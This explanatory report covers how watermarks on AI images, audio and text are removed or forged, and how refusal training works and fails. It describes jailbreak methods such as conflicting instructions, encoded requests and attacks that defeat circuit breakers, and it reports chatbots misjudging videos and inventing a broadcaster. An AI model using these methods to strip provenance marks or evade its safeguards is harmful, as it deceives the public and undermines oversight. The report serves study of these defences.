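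The pictures redrawn by the strongest regeneration attacks also scored at or near the top on automated measures of how attractive and technically sound a picture is. The attacks changed details of the original, which would matter to someone who wants an exact copy of an artist's work, but much less to someone who only needs a convincing picture of a flooded street.

Watermarks built in during generation survived redrawing much better, especially Gaussian Shading and MaXsive. They also caused no meaningful loss of image quality, but each is tied to its generator.

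In the benchmark by Abud and colleagues, StegaStamp was the most robust overall of the watermarks added after an image is generated, but it also made the most visible changes. The fifth-placed contest team still defeated it on every image, using an attack designed for it. Abud and colleagues ran the same attacks against every scheme and acknowledge that fully tailored ones might give different results. Their benchmark also leaves out SynthID, so it doesn't directly measure how robust the mark on images from Google and OpenAI is.

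### Sound

Audio marks have a similar weakness. They generally survive conventional processing but not a neural network that rebuilds the sound. In tests reported in *DuraMark* (2026), AudioSeal and two other established marks survived added noise, filtering and MP3 compression, but all three became unreliable when the speech passed through some neural codecs, which compress speech to a short code and use a neural network to reconstruct it. The detection rate for DuraMark, a newer mark built into the timing of generated speech, stayed above 95% throughout.

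The same three marks survived two programs that clean up noisy speech. But *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) compared several kinds of clean-up program and found that those using a language model to regenerate the speech removed marks most effectively. Clean-up programs can remove a faint watermark because it is a kind of noise.

Newer designs do better. *VocBulwark* (2026) reports that a mark added by the speech generator could still be read with 99.9% accuracy after a speed change and 99.3% after cropping. *MARC* (2026) tested a mark for models that generate speech piece by piece. In one set of tests, its detector read 97% of the message bits correctly after MP3 compression and between 95% and 99% after other codecs, including neural ones. In both cases, the scheme's developers ran the tests and chose the attacks.

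*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that a mark trained against two efficient neural codecs also held up well against others not used in training. This robustness matters even when nobody is trying to remove the mark. Neural codecs may be useful for sending speech over slow connections, and if phone or messaging companies adopt them, ordinary voice messages could lose their marks.

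### Forgery

A forger can copy a watermark from an AI-generated picture onto another existing picture, or generate a new picture that carries the same watermark. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, covers both methods and describes an attack that needs only one watermarked picture. Since companies watermark pictures they expect people to share, a forger should have no trouble finding one.

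*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, April 2026) tested seven existing schemes that build the mark into a generated image. The attacker did not know the scheme or have access to the generator's weights, but could use a substitute image model. Before the attacks, every detector found the mark in all the marked pictures. The table shows the results of the attack that did the most damage overall, with a false-positive rate of 1% on unmarked pictures.

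| Scheme | Marked pictures still detected after removal | Unmarked pictures accepted after forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | 0% | 100% |
| RingID | 1% | 100% |
| ZoDiac | 0% | 100% |
| ROBIN | 0% | 95% |
| Tree-Ring | 0% | 73% |
| SEAL | 0% | 48% |
| Shallow Diffuse | 0% | 11% |
| ISTS (the researchers' own) | 18% | 0% |

Gaussian Shading was among the schemes that best survived redrawing in the WARP tests, but here it failed completely against both removal and forgery. Most of these schemes hide the same pattern in every picture, so an attacker can learn a good deal about the rest from one picture. ISTS varies the pattern's position and timing with the content of the picture, which explains much of its resistance. It still isn't secure, since a different forgery method fooled its detector 37% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues consider its worst-case results unsatisfactory.

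Each attack test used only 100 pairs of pictures, but other work supports their results. *PP-Mark* (2026) found that detectors accepted 92% to 97% of forgeries of Tree-Ring and all forgeries of Gaussian Shading, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attacker in that test used the same image model as the target, which makes forgery easiest. A company's watermark would be harder to forge if the company kept its generator private, though neither experiment measured how much harder.

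Marks added after generation can also be removed or forged. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that can do either using one marked picture and no knowledge of the scheme. If a scheme has a public encoder and no secret key, anyone can forge its mark by running the encoder. Abud and colleagues also found that applying such a scheme a second time usually erased the first mark, so a third party could replace a company's identifier with its own.

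For text, Li and colleagues studied forgers who first learn which words a green-list watermark favors by prompting the watermarked model. With one such method, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forged texts, but only 47% to 64% both fooled the detector and passed the quality check. The method also needs the model's probabilities for each word, which ordinary chatbot users usually can't see.

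But a forger may not need to learn the watermark's pattern. Someone could take a long watermarked answer from a company's chatbot, add one false or offensive sentence and publish the result as the company's work. Most of the marked words would remain, so the detector would still flag the text. Making a watermark better at surviving edits therefore also makes this kind of forgery easier.

The main defence against forgery is to tie the mark to the content. MetaSeal, a scheme proposed by Zhou and colleagues, embeds a cryptographic signature in the image that is based on what the image shows. A signature copied to another picture won't match it, and malicious changes to the original become visible.

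### The impossibility theorem

Designers have answered many of these attacks with better schemes, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without a significant loss of quality. The proof holds even if the attacker doesn't know the key or the scheme. They distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones, which resist only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits.

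It rests on two assumptions about the attacker:

1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether an altered output answers the original request as well as before.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of such changes can lead from one good output to any other.

The argument begins with the observation that an attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of the output. For example, a student who wants to cheat can use any essay that would get the same grade, even if it says something different.

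The attacker starts with the marked output and makes a small random change. The attacker keeps the change if the quality is at least as good as the original's, and otherwise discards it and tries another. Repeating this produces a random walk through the set of good outputs. The choice of steps doesn't depend on the secret key, so after enough of them the result is almost independent of the key. The detector will then flag it with a probability of at most about its false-positive rate, as with any other text written without the key.

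In its simplest form, the theorem guarantees the attacker a success rate of about:

(1 − f)/2

With a false-positive rate f of 10%, this success rate is 45%. It is divided by two because the simple version makes its second assumption only for outputs of at least a certain middling quality. If the assumption also holds for the rest, the success rate approaches 1 − f, or 90% in this example. Lowering the false-positive rate protects innocent writers from false accusations, but it also strengthens the attacker's guarantee by leaving more good outputs unflagged.

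If a question has only one correct answer, that answer cannot carry a watermark, so it doesn't matter that the random walk has no other correct answer to move to.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token passages from the model Llama 2. The average detection score for the green-list watermark fell from z ≈ 6.2 to 1.6. They asked GPT-4 to compare the altered and original texts on a scale from −1, a strong preference for the original, to +1. The average was −0.09, a slight preference for the original, but it includes only the texts on which the attack succeeded. The model that altered the texts was much weaker than Llama 2. GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's passages to ones the weaker model wrote by itself in all 40 comparisons. The attack also worked on two image watermarks.

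### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem gives no figure for how many steps the attacker needs, and a walk that takes years is no threat. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested walks of up to 1,000 changes per text. After a long enough walk, it would be impossible to tell which of two starting texts an altered text came from. But language models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, although a few cases needed a stronger model.

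Judging quality was also harder than the theorem assumes. The best automated judge scored only about 77% when compared with human opinions on whether a change had made a text worse. An attacker who relies on such a judge will keep some bad changes and throw away some good ones. The attacks removed the mark from 26% of texts, but when people checked the results, only about 10% had both lost the mark and kept their quality.

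These results show that this attack is slow and often spoils the text. The theorem only describes what happens once its conditions are met, so the results don't refute it. A text can also lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original, as the successful 26% did. The quality judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected judging to get easier as models improve.

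More importantly, an attacker can choose an easier method. In tests by Schäfer and colleagues, a single paraphrase hid the SynthID-Text mark in more than half of passages. The paraphrasing model was better than the one that wrote the text. Harel-Canada and colleagues would regard that as too easy, because someone with an equally good model that adds no watermark could ask it for a new essay. This is a fair point about the theorem, but it doesn't help a teacher much, because the student may well have access to such a model.

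The stronger reply is that many people never try to remove a watermark. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay written by a chatbot that uses SynthID-Text, and 100 of them paraphrase the text first. At the detection rates in the table above, the detector would flag about 941 essays. If a propagandist used the same chatbot to write 1,000 articles and paraphrased them all, the detector would flag about 423. The watermark is therefore much more useful when few people try to remove it. None of these experiments measured how many real users try, so the figure of 100 students is only an illustration.

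Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks have uses. They let a company filter its own output from the data it uses to train new models, and they make cheating and mass deception less convenient. But a missing watermark is never good evidence that a person made something, since the people with the most reason to hide their use of AI are the most likely to have removed the mark.

### Watermarks with proven guarantees

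Mathematicians have also proved positive results, which are compatible with the theorem because they guarantee less. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a text watermark that no one with realistic computing power can detect without the key, even by asking the model many questions. The watermark therefore causes no loss of quality that a user could notice, because any such loss would reveal it.

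In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), Christ and Gunn then made such marks tolerate errors. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. A pseudorandom code does the same, but its output looks like random noise to anyone without the key. As in Aaronson's method, the software picks words using this output instead of random numbers. The detector reconstructs an imperfect copy of the code from the words, and the redundancy lets it recognise the code despite the errors.

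*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) sets out three properties that such a watermark should have: undetectability, soundness and robustness. Soundness means that the detector has a negligible chance of flagging any text written independently of the key. Robustness means that the mark survives any small number of edits, even if the person making them knows the key. Robustness is far stronger than a good benchmark result because it covers attacks that no one has invented yet.

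Whether a watermark survives editing depends on the number and kind of edits. Replacing a word damages the code at one point, but inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it, so the detector can no longer align the text with the code. Christ and Gunn's original codes could handle a fixed share of replacements and deletions if they occurred at random. According to *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026), a 2025 successor was the first code made of 0s and 1s to withstand a fixed share of insertions, deletions and replacements, but it relied on a less established mathematical conjecture. The 2026 paper extended this kind of protection to codes with a public key. All of these guarantees cover only limited editing, so a full paraphrase or translation can still remove the watermark.

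An undetectable watermark can still be forged. *Reject and Report* (2026) demonstrates this with an image watermark based on pseudorandom codes. The researchers took the mark from a single picture and transferred it to a real photograph from a US military archive. They propose a detector that can recognise and report such forgeries.

For text, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) proposes digital signatures that tolerate some changes. Correcting a single comma would invalidate an ordinary digital signature. A more tolerant one has to stay valid after a copy-editor's changes but not after a forger's. The size of a change is a poor guide to which kind it is, because deleting the word "not" can reverse what a company's chatbot appears to have said.

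## Do marks on AI content help once it circulates?

Even a watermark that can't be removed is useless if nobody checks for it. Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded high street with an image generator and posts it as news. Readers will learn that the picture is AI-generated only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives the upload, and the platform checks for it and displays a label. Any of these steps can fail without anyone attacking the mark.

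### From the generator to the viewer

Many generators never add a mark. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators found through Google Search, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They prompted each for at least two images, including a deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person, place or event), and searched the images, documentation and any available code for marks. Only 19 of the 50 generators (38%) used a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images.

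| Kind of generator | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the company's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Uses another company's model over the internet | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Uses others' models under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

Companies usually marked pictures in their own apps, but the mark was often missing when another service used the same model. The 38% figure is a share of generators, and the large companies that mark their output also produce many pictures, so the share of AI pictures with a mark was probably higher. The researchers may also have missed secret watermarks that have no public detector. But 11 of the 19 generators used metadata without a watermark, and metadata often doesn't survive sharing.

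Even fewer generators, nine in all, added a visible mark, and five of those let users remove it, in some cases for a fee. Since August 2026, Google has also let users remove its visible marks, though the invisible SynthID watermark stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Viewers then need software to detect the remaining mark.

Marks can also be lost when content is uploaded. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a C2PA record, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record, although several of their owners, including Google and Meta, help run the coalition behind C2PA. Only YouTube labelled the video, in a description viewers had to click to open, and the label said "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning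 AI. The test used only one video.

A platform can read the record before discarding it and still label the post. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators. An Adobe executive who helps lead the C2PA effort told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

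Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, and the results were somewhat better. According to its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. All the material came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, so the test was easier than one that included material from small apps and downloaded models.

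The failures can be fixed, at least for files that arrive with their marks intact. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Meta did not appear to be attaching C2PA records to pictures from its meta.ai service.

When the software fails, platforms rely largely on whoever posts fake material to disclose it. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video in which a voice like Donald Trump's berated his Cabinet. The video had no AI label, and more than 3 million people saw it within days.

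Some viewers ask a chatbot whether a video is real, but the answer can mislead them. The company NewsGuard tested three chatbots on Sora videos that still had their visible watermarks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Grok failed to identify 30% of the videos as AI-generated and ChatGPT missed 7.5%, while Gemini identified them all. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist. The three chatbots disclosed their inability to detect AI content in only 2.5% to 13% of cases.

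### Do labels change what people believe?

A label can inform people who see it. Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, The Washington Post reported. The European Commission tested icons for AI content in several countries, and versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

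Readers don't fully separate being AI-generated from being false. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) ran two online experiments on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

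Such a label therefore acts as a mild warning that also discredits accurate material. Fewer people might trust a genuine flood alert if the council illustrated it with a labelled AI picture. Patchy labelling could cause the opposite mistake. If a platform labels only a third of its AI pictures, users may assume that the rest are photographs.

### Who can check a file?

Someone who doubts a picture can look for the mark directly if they know which detector to use. On 6 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. It accepts images, video and sound, and finds marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026). Google sets daily limits and bans automated bulk checks, so a newspaper can check a suspicious picture, but a platform can't use the site to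 screen everything its users upload.

Google has published no accuracy figures for the site. In Google's own tests, SynthID-O, the version for partners, detected 99.72% of marked images under the worst of a set of alterations, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The next best scheme detected 83.37%. But ordinary use can defeat the detector. Journalists at the EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, found that the detector missed a Google image when they photographed the image on a screen.

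Other companies' detectors also have gaps. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's checked images and sound but not video. A Reuters test cited by the EBU found that Meta's missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped. The publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published in August 2026. Seven providers appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

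Access to Claude's text detector is much narrower. Anthropic offers a private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and to some businesses that must check their own output. Anyone can use its separate tool for checking the C2PA records on files. Keeping the text detector private makes it harder for an attacker to test whether an edit has removed the mark. It also means that a student accused by a university with access can't check the result independently.

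### Reading the result

A file can be AI-generated even if a detector finds no mark. It may have come from a generator that doesn't mark its output, such as some older or downloaded models, or it may have lost its mark through editing or deliberate removal.

Finding no mark is stronger evidence that a file was not made by AI when more AI files carry a readable mark. Suppose half of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, and a detector finds a mark on 200 of those 500 and on none of the others. Of the 800 pictures with no detected mark, 300 are AI-generated, so the chance that any one of them is AI-generated is 37.5%, down from 50% before the check. If the detector found marks on 475 of the 500 AI pictures, the chance would fall to about 5%. Finding no mark is weaker evidence when the person who made the file had a reason to hide the use of AI.

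A positive result can also mislead. Suppose a university uses a detector with a 1% false-positive rate to check 10,000 essays that students wrote without AI. The detector will wrongly flag about 100 of them. If the university also receives 500 AI-written essays and the detector catches 80%, it will flag another 400, so one in five flagged essays will be human-written. With only 50 AI-written essays, it would catch 40, and about 71% of the flagged essays would be human-written.

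Each student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with every check. A student who hands in 40 honest essays during a degree has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. The green-list threshold described earlier has a theoretical false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, so it would most likely flag none of the 10,000 honest essays.

Showing that a detector's false-positive rate is low requires a large sample of human writing. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* describes a test of three detectors that look for stylistic clues, run by the research group Epoch AI. The detectors did almost perfectly on plain AI text but missed up to one in five texts in which a model imitated a particular author. The test included 495 passages by people. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a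 true false-positive rate of about 0.6%, or 60 essays in 10,000. The uncertainty is greater still because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, several passages came from each author and so were not fully independent.

Even a correct detection doesn't prove misconduct. A student might write an essay in Polish and ask Claude to translate it. The translation can carry a strong watermark although all the ideas are the student's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that the same may happen to press officers who use Claude to tidy up their own press releases. Anthropic explains this on its help page, but United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that a professor, employer or court may act on a result without having read that page.

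### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act turned marking from a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can read, and to make it detectable as AI-generated or altered. The methods must have four qualities, which Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains as follows:

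- effective: people can understand the detection result;
- reliable: the method correctly identifies AI-generated or altered content;
- robust: it works well under varied conditions;
- interoperable: it works across different companies and systems.

The law requires these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost and the state of the art into account. A company therefore doesn't break the law merely because a skilled attacker can remove its watermark. The law exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies.

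Article 50(4) covers deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems in their work. They must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply to text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, and that grace period has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A large company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

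In June 2026, independent experts completed a voluntary guide for companies, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). For images, video, sound and text in document files, it requires at least two layers of marking: a signed metadata record and an invisible watermark. The experts concluded that no single technique currently has all four qualities.

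Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Passages under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) need no mark. Companies may use a single technique for other content if they can prove that it performs at least as well as two layers. This may be hard to prove because no agreed benchmarks exist yet. For now, companies can rely on their own documented tests, which national authorities may review.

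Signatories must also provide a detector, normally for free, although they may restrict text detection to verified experts because it is less reliable. Today, someone with a picture of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. According to Freshfields, they could, for instance, run a shared detector or add a public signal to each file that identifies which detector to use.

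By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code, including 103 that signed the part on marking, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among them. Midjourney and Stability AI, which make well-known image generators, aren't on the list. They must still obey the law and show that their own methods are adequate.

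The biggest gap is at the platforms. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a platform that only hosts other people's content generally doesn't count as a deployer. Very large platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. A generator could therefore fully meet its Article 50 duty, but viewers might still see no label because the platform stripped or ignored the mark. The platform audits described above were all done before August 2026, so they can't show whether the new rules have changed this.

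California and China put more direct duties on platforms. Since August 2026, California has required AI providers with at least 1 million users to offer a public detector. A California law signed in October 2025 also requires large platforms to make information about whether content is AI-generated "conspicuously available". China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and add a label when it shows that AI made the content.

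### Is marking worth the burden?

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that people have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. Her statement accompanied the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Bontcheva and colleagues add that people find AI content increasingly hard to recognise, which makes fraud, impersonation and large-scale manipulation easier.

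The journalist Mike Masnick argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that the EU law targets a threat that never really materialized. He says people have correctly identified most AI-altered content, and that the bigger problem has been guilty people dismissing genuine footage as deepfakes. He expects people who dislike any use of AI to use the watermark against honest users, because it shows only whether AI was used, not how.

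His claim about the threat is difficult to test, because people can only count the fakes they recognise. The unlabelled Trump video reached millions, but view counts don't measure how many people believed it. His concern about honest users is better supported, since a text watermark can't distinguish a translation from a ghostwritten essay. Someone determined to deceive people can avoid the mark by using one of the many tools that don't add it.

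Masnick also criticises Anthropic for marking more than the law requires, including text that Claude has only corrected, and for doing so worldwide. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. Masnick doubts this, because websites often restrict features by country. But the AI Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. Text that Claude writes for a user in Texas may end up on a website in Paris, and it would have no mark if Anthropic marked text only for users in the EU.

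Marking is easier to justify for pictures, video and sound than for text. Detectors find intact image marks almost every time, and a careless user who reposts a fake flood picture has no reason to remove the mark. Text marks are weaker, and the people most likely to be harmed by a misunderstood result are students and writers who used AI in permitted ways.

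## How are models trained to refuse, and why does the training give way?

Refusal training changes what a model is likely to write in response to a harmful request, whereas a watermark is useful only after the model has produced something.

Training starts with a base model, which has learned from a huge collection of text to predict the next word and does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Training it to refuse works very well against users who simply ask for something harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested 330 harmful instructions on two small models, Llama 2 and Gemma. The base versions gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of them, while the chat versions, which had gone through safety training, did so for 0% and 2%.

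### From example refusals to a reward

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. When a request is harmful, the example answer is a refusal. Training makes the model more likely to produce each word of the example answer, given the request and the words before it.

No set of examples can cover everything users might ask, so most developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

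1. The model writes several answers to a request, and people choose the better ones.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, an answer that scores 2 points more than another has about an 88% chance of being the one people prefer.
3. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

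The reward model only imitates the human raters, so a model that chases its scores too hard may end up writing strange text that scores well but that nobody wants. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training then tries to maximise the average value of:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward for answer y to request x. The probability of that answer is π(y|x) under the model in training and π₀(y|x) under the original, and β sets how strong the penalty is. If β = 0.1 and the model in training is 20 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, the penalty takes about 0.3 points off that answer's reward. The average of the logarithm over the answers of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

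Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative that trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, without a separate reward model. It makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

All these methods depend on the quality of the judgments used in training. Bengio and colleagues note that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. An AI system can instead judge the answers against a list of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. This requires far fewer human ratings, and the developer can change the rules by editing the list.

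### Teaching the model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) identifies a weakness shared by RLHF and Constitutional AI. Developers use the rules to label the training examples, but never teach the model the rules themselves, so it has to infer them from the labels. OpenAI's alternative is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It has four steps:

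1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it requests together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and record its reasoning and answers. Then delete the policy from the records.
3. Train the model on the best of these records, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it unprompted.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can read the policy.

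OpenAI reported that the resulting model, o1, was better at avoiding harmful answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that it refused harmless requests less often.

The method may work less well when a small model learns from a larger model's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small open models this way and found that they kept some unsafe tendencies of their base models. A model that gave one unsafe answer to a request often gave safe answers on most other tries. Choosing the answer out of eight that least resembled the base model's behaviour cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered scores by 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The largest of these models had 14 billion weights, so the result may not apply to leading systems.

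### A safe answer in place of a refusal

A flat refusal is a poor response when the same information has good and bad uses. OpenAI's "safe completions" method trains the model to focus on whether its answer is safe more than on the user's intent. If a user asks how thieves steal cars, the model can describe well-known methods in general terms but leave out working instructions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

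In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1, so the model can't make up for a seriously unsafe answer by being more helpful. For example, complete instructions for a crime might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that points to a lawful alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6.

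OpenAI tested this on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were released products that also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, some of which were harmless.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
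| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The safe-completion models' mistakes also tended to be less serious. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in the controlled pair, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit activity, according to automated grading. Later research has kept moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

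### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, developers create attacks on their own model and then train it to refuse them. Anthropic's Claude v1.3, from 2023, is an example. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4, but for every harmful request in their main test, at least one other kind of attack succeeded.

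Bengio and colleagues described the same pattern in 2025. Researchers had found better and more efficient adversarial training methods, but attackers kept inventing attacks that the training hadn't covered. One public contest produced more than 60,000 successful prompt injections.

Circuit breakers are meant to avoid this race by acting on the model's internal computation, whatever the wording of the attack. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read and written so far. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains the model to divert activations associated with harmful output, which disrupts the answer. The researchers could see this diversion even when a harmful answer had already begun.

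The original tests suggested that circuit breakers were highly robust, even against attackers who could alter the numbers that represent the input. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few changes to that type of attack and succeeded every time. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't attack it this way because they can only enter text, but the result shows that the model could still produce harmful answers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that attacks tailored to other activation-based defences have also defeated them.

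Circuit breakers seem to reduce general ability only slightly. When *AnchorRep* (2026) retrained a Llama 3 model using the official recipe, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by 0.18 from 6.44. The version that the inventors released had scored 0.76 higher than the original model, but the retraining did not reproduce that gain.

### Competing goals and gaps in coverage

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. The first is that a model's goals can conflict. Training rewards the model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and avoiding harm, and an attacker can write a request for which avoiding harm conflicts with the other two. The drift penalty in RLHF contributes to the conflict because it keeps the model close to one that never learned to refuse. OpenAI also rewarded InstructGPT, whose training method GPT-4 inherited,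 for predicting ordinary text well.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave GPT-4 harmful requests along with instructions that worked against refusing. It gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests. When they reversed the instructions but kept the same format, it gave none, so the conflict between instructions and safety, rather than the unusual format, seems to have caused the failures.

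The other explanation is that safety training covers far less than the vast range of text from which a model learns its abilities. The model may therefore understand a request in a form that it has never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues disguised requests with an encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the text.

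Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not solve either problem, and that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Deliberative alignment is a step in that direction, since the model can use its full reasoning ability to work out whether a request is harmful. In an OpenAI example, o1 decoded a disguised request, found that its policy prohibited an answer, and refused. Safe completions reduce the conflict between helpfulness and safety by combining them in one reward.

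*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may resist several attack techniques individually but can still fail to refuse when an attacker combines them. Training examples can cover each technique, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques.

### The first few words

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. When the researchers made base models, which had no safety training, start their answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2–16% for Llama 2 and from 85% to 1–14% for Gemma. Training on ordinary text already enables a base model to continue a refusal, so safety training can achieve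 most of its effect by changing only the opening.

They also compared the probabilities that each chat model and its base model gave to every word of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few words and much less after that.

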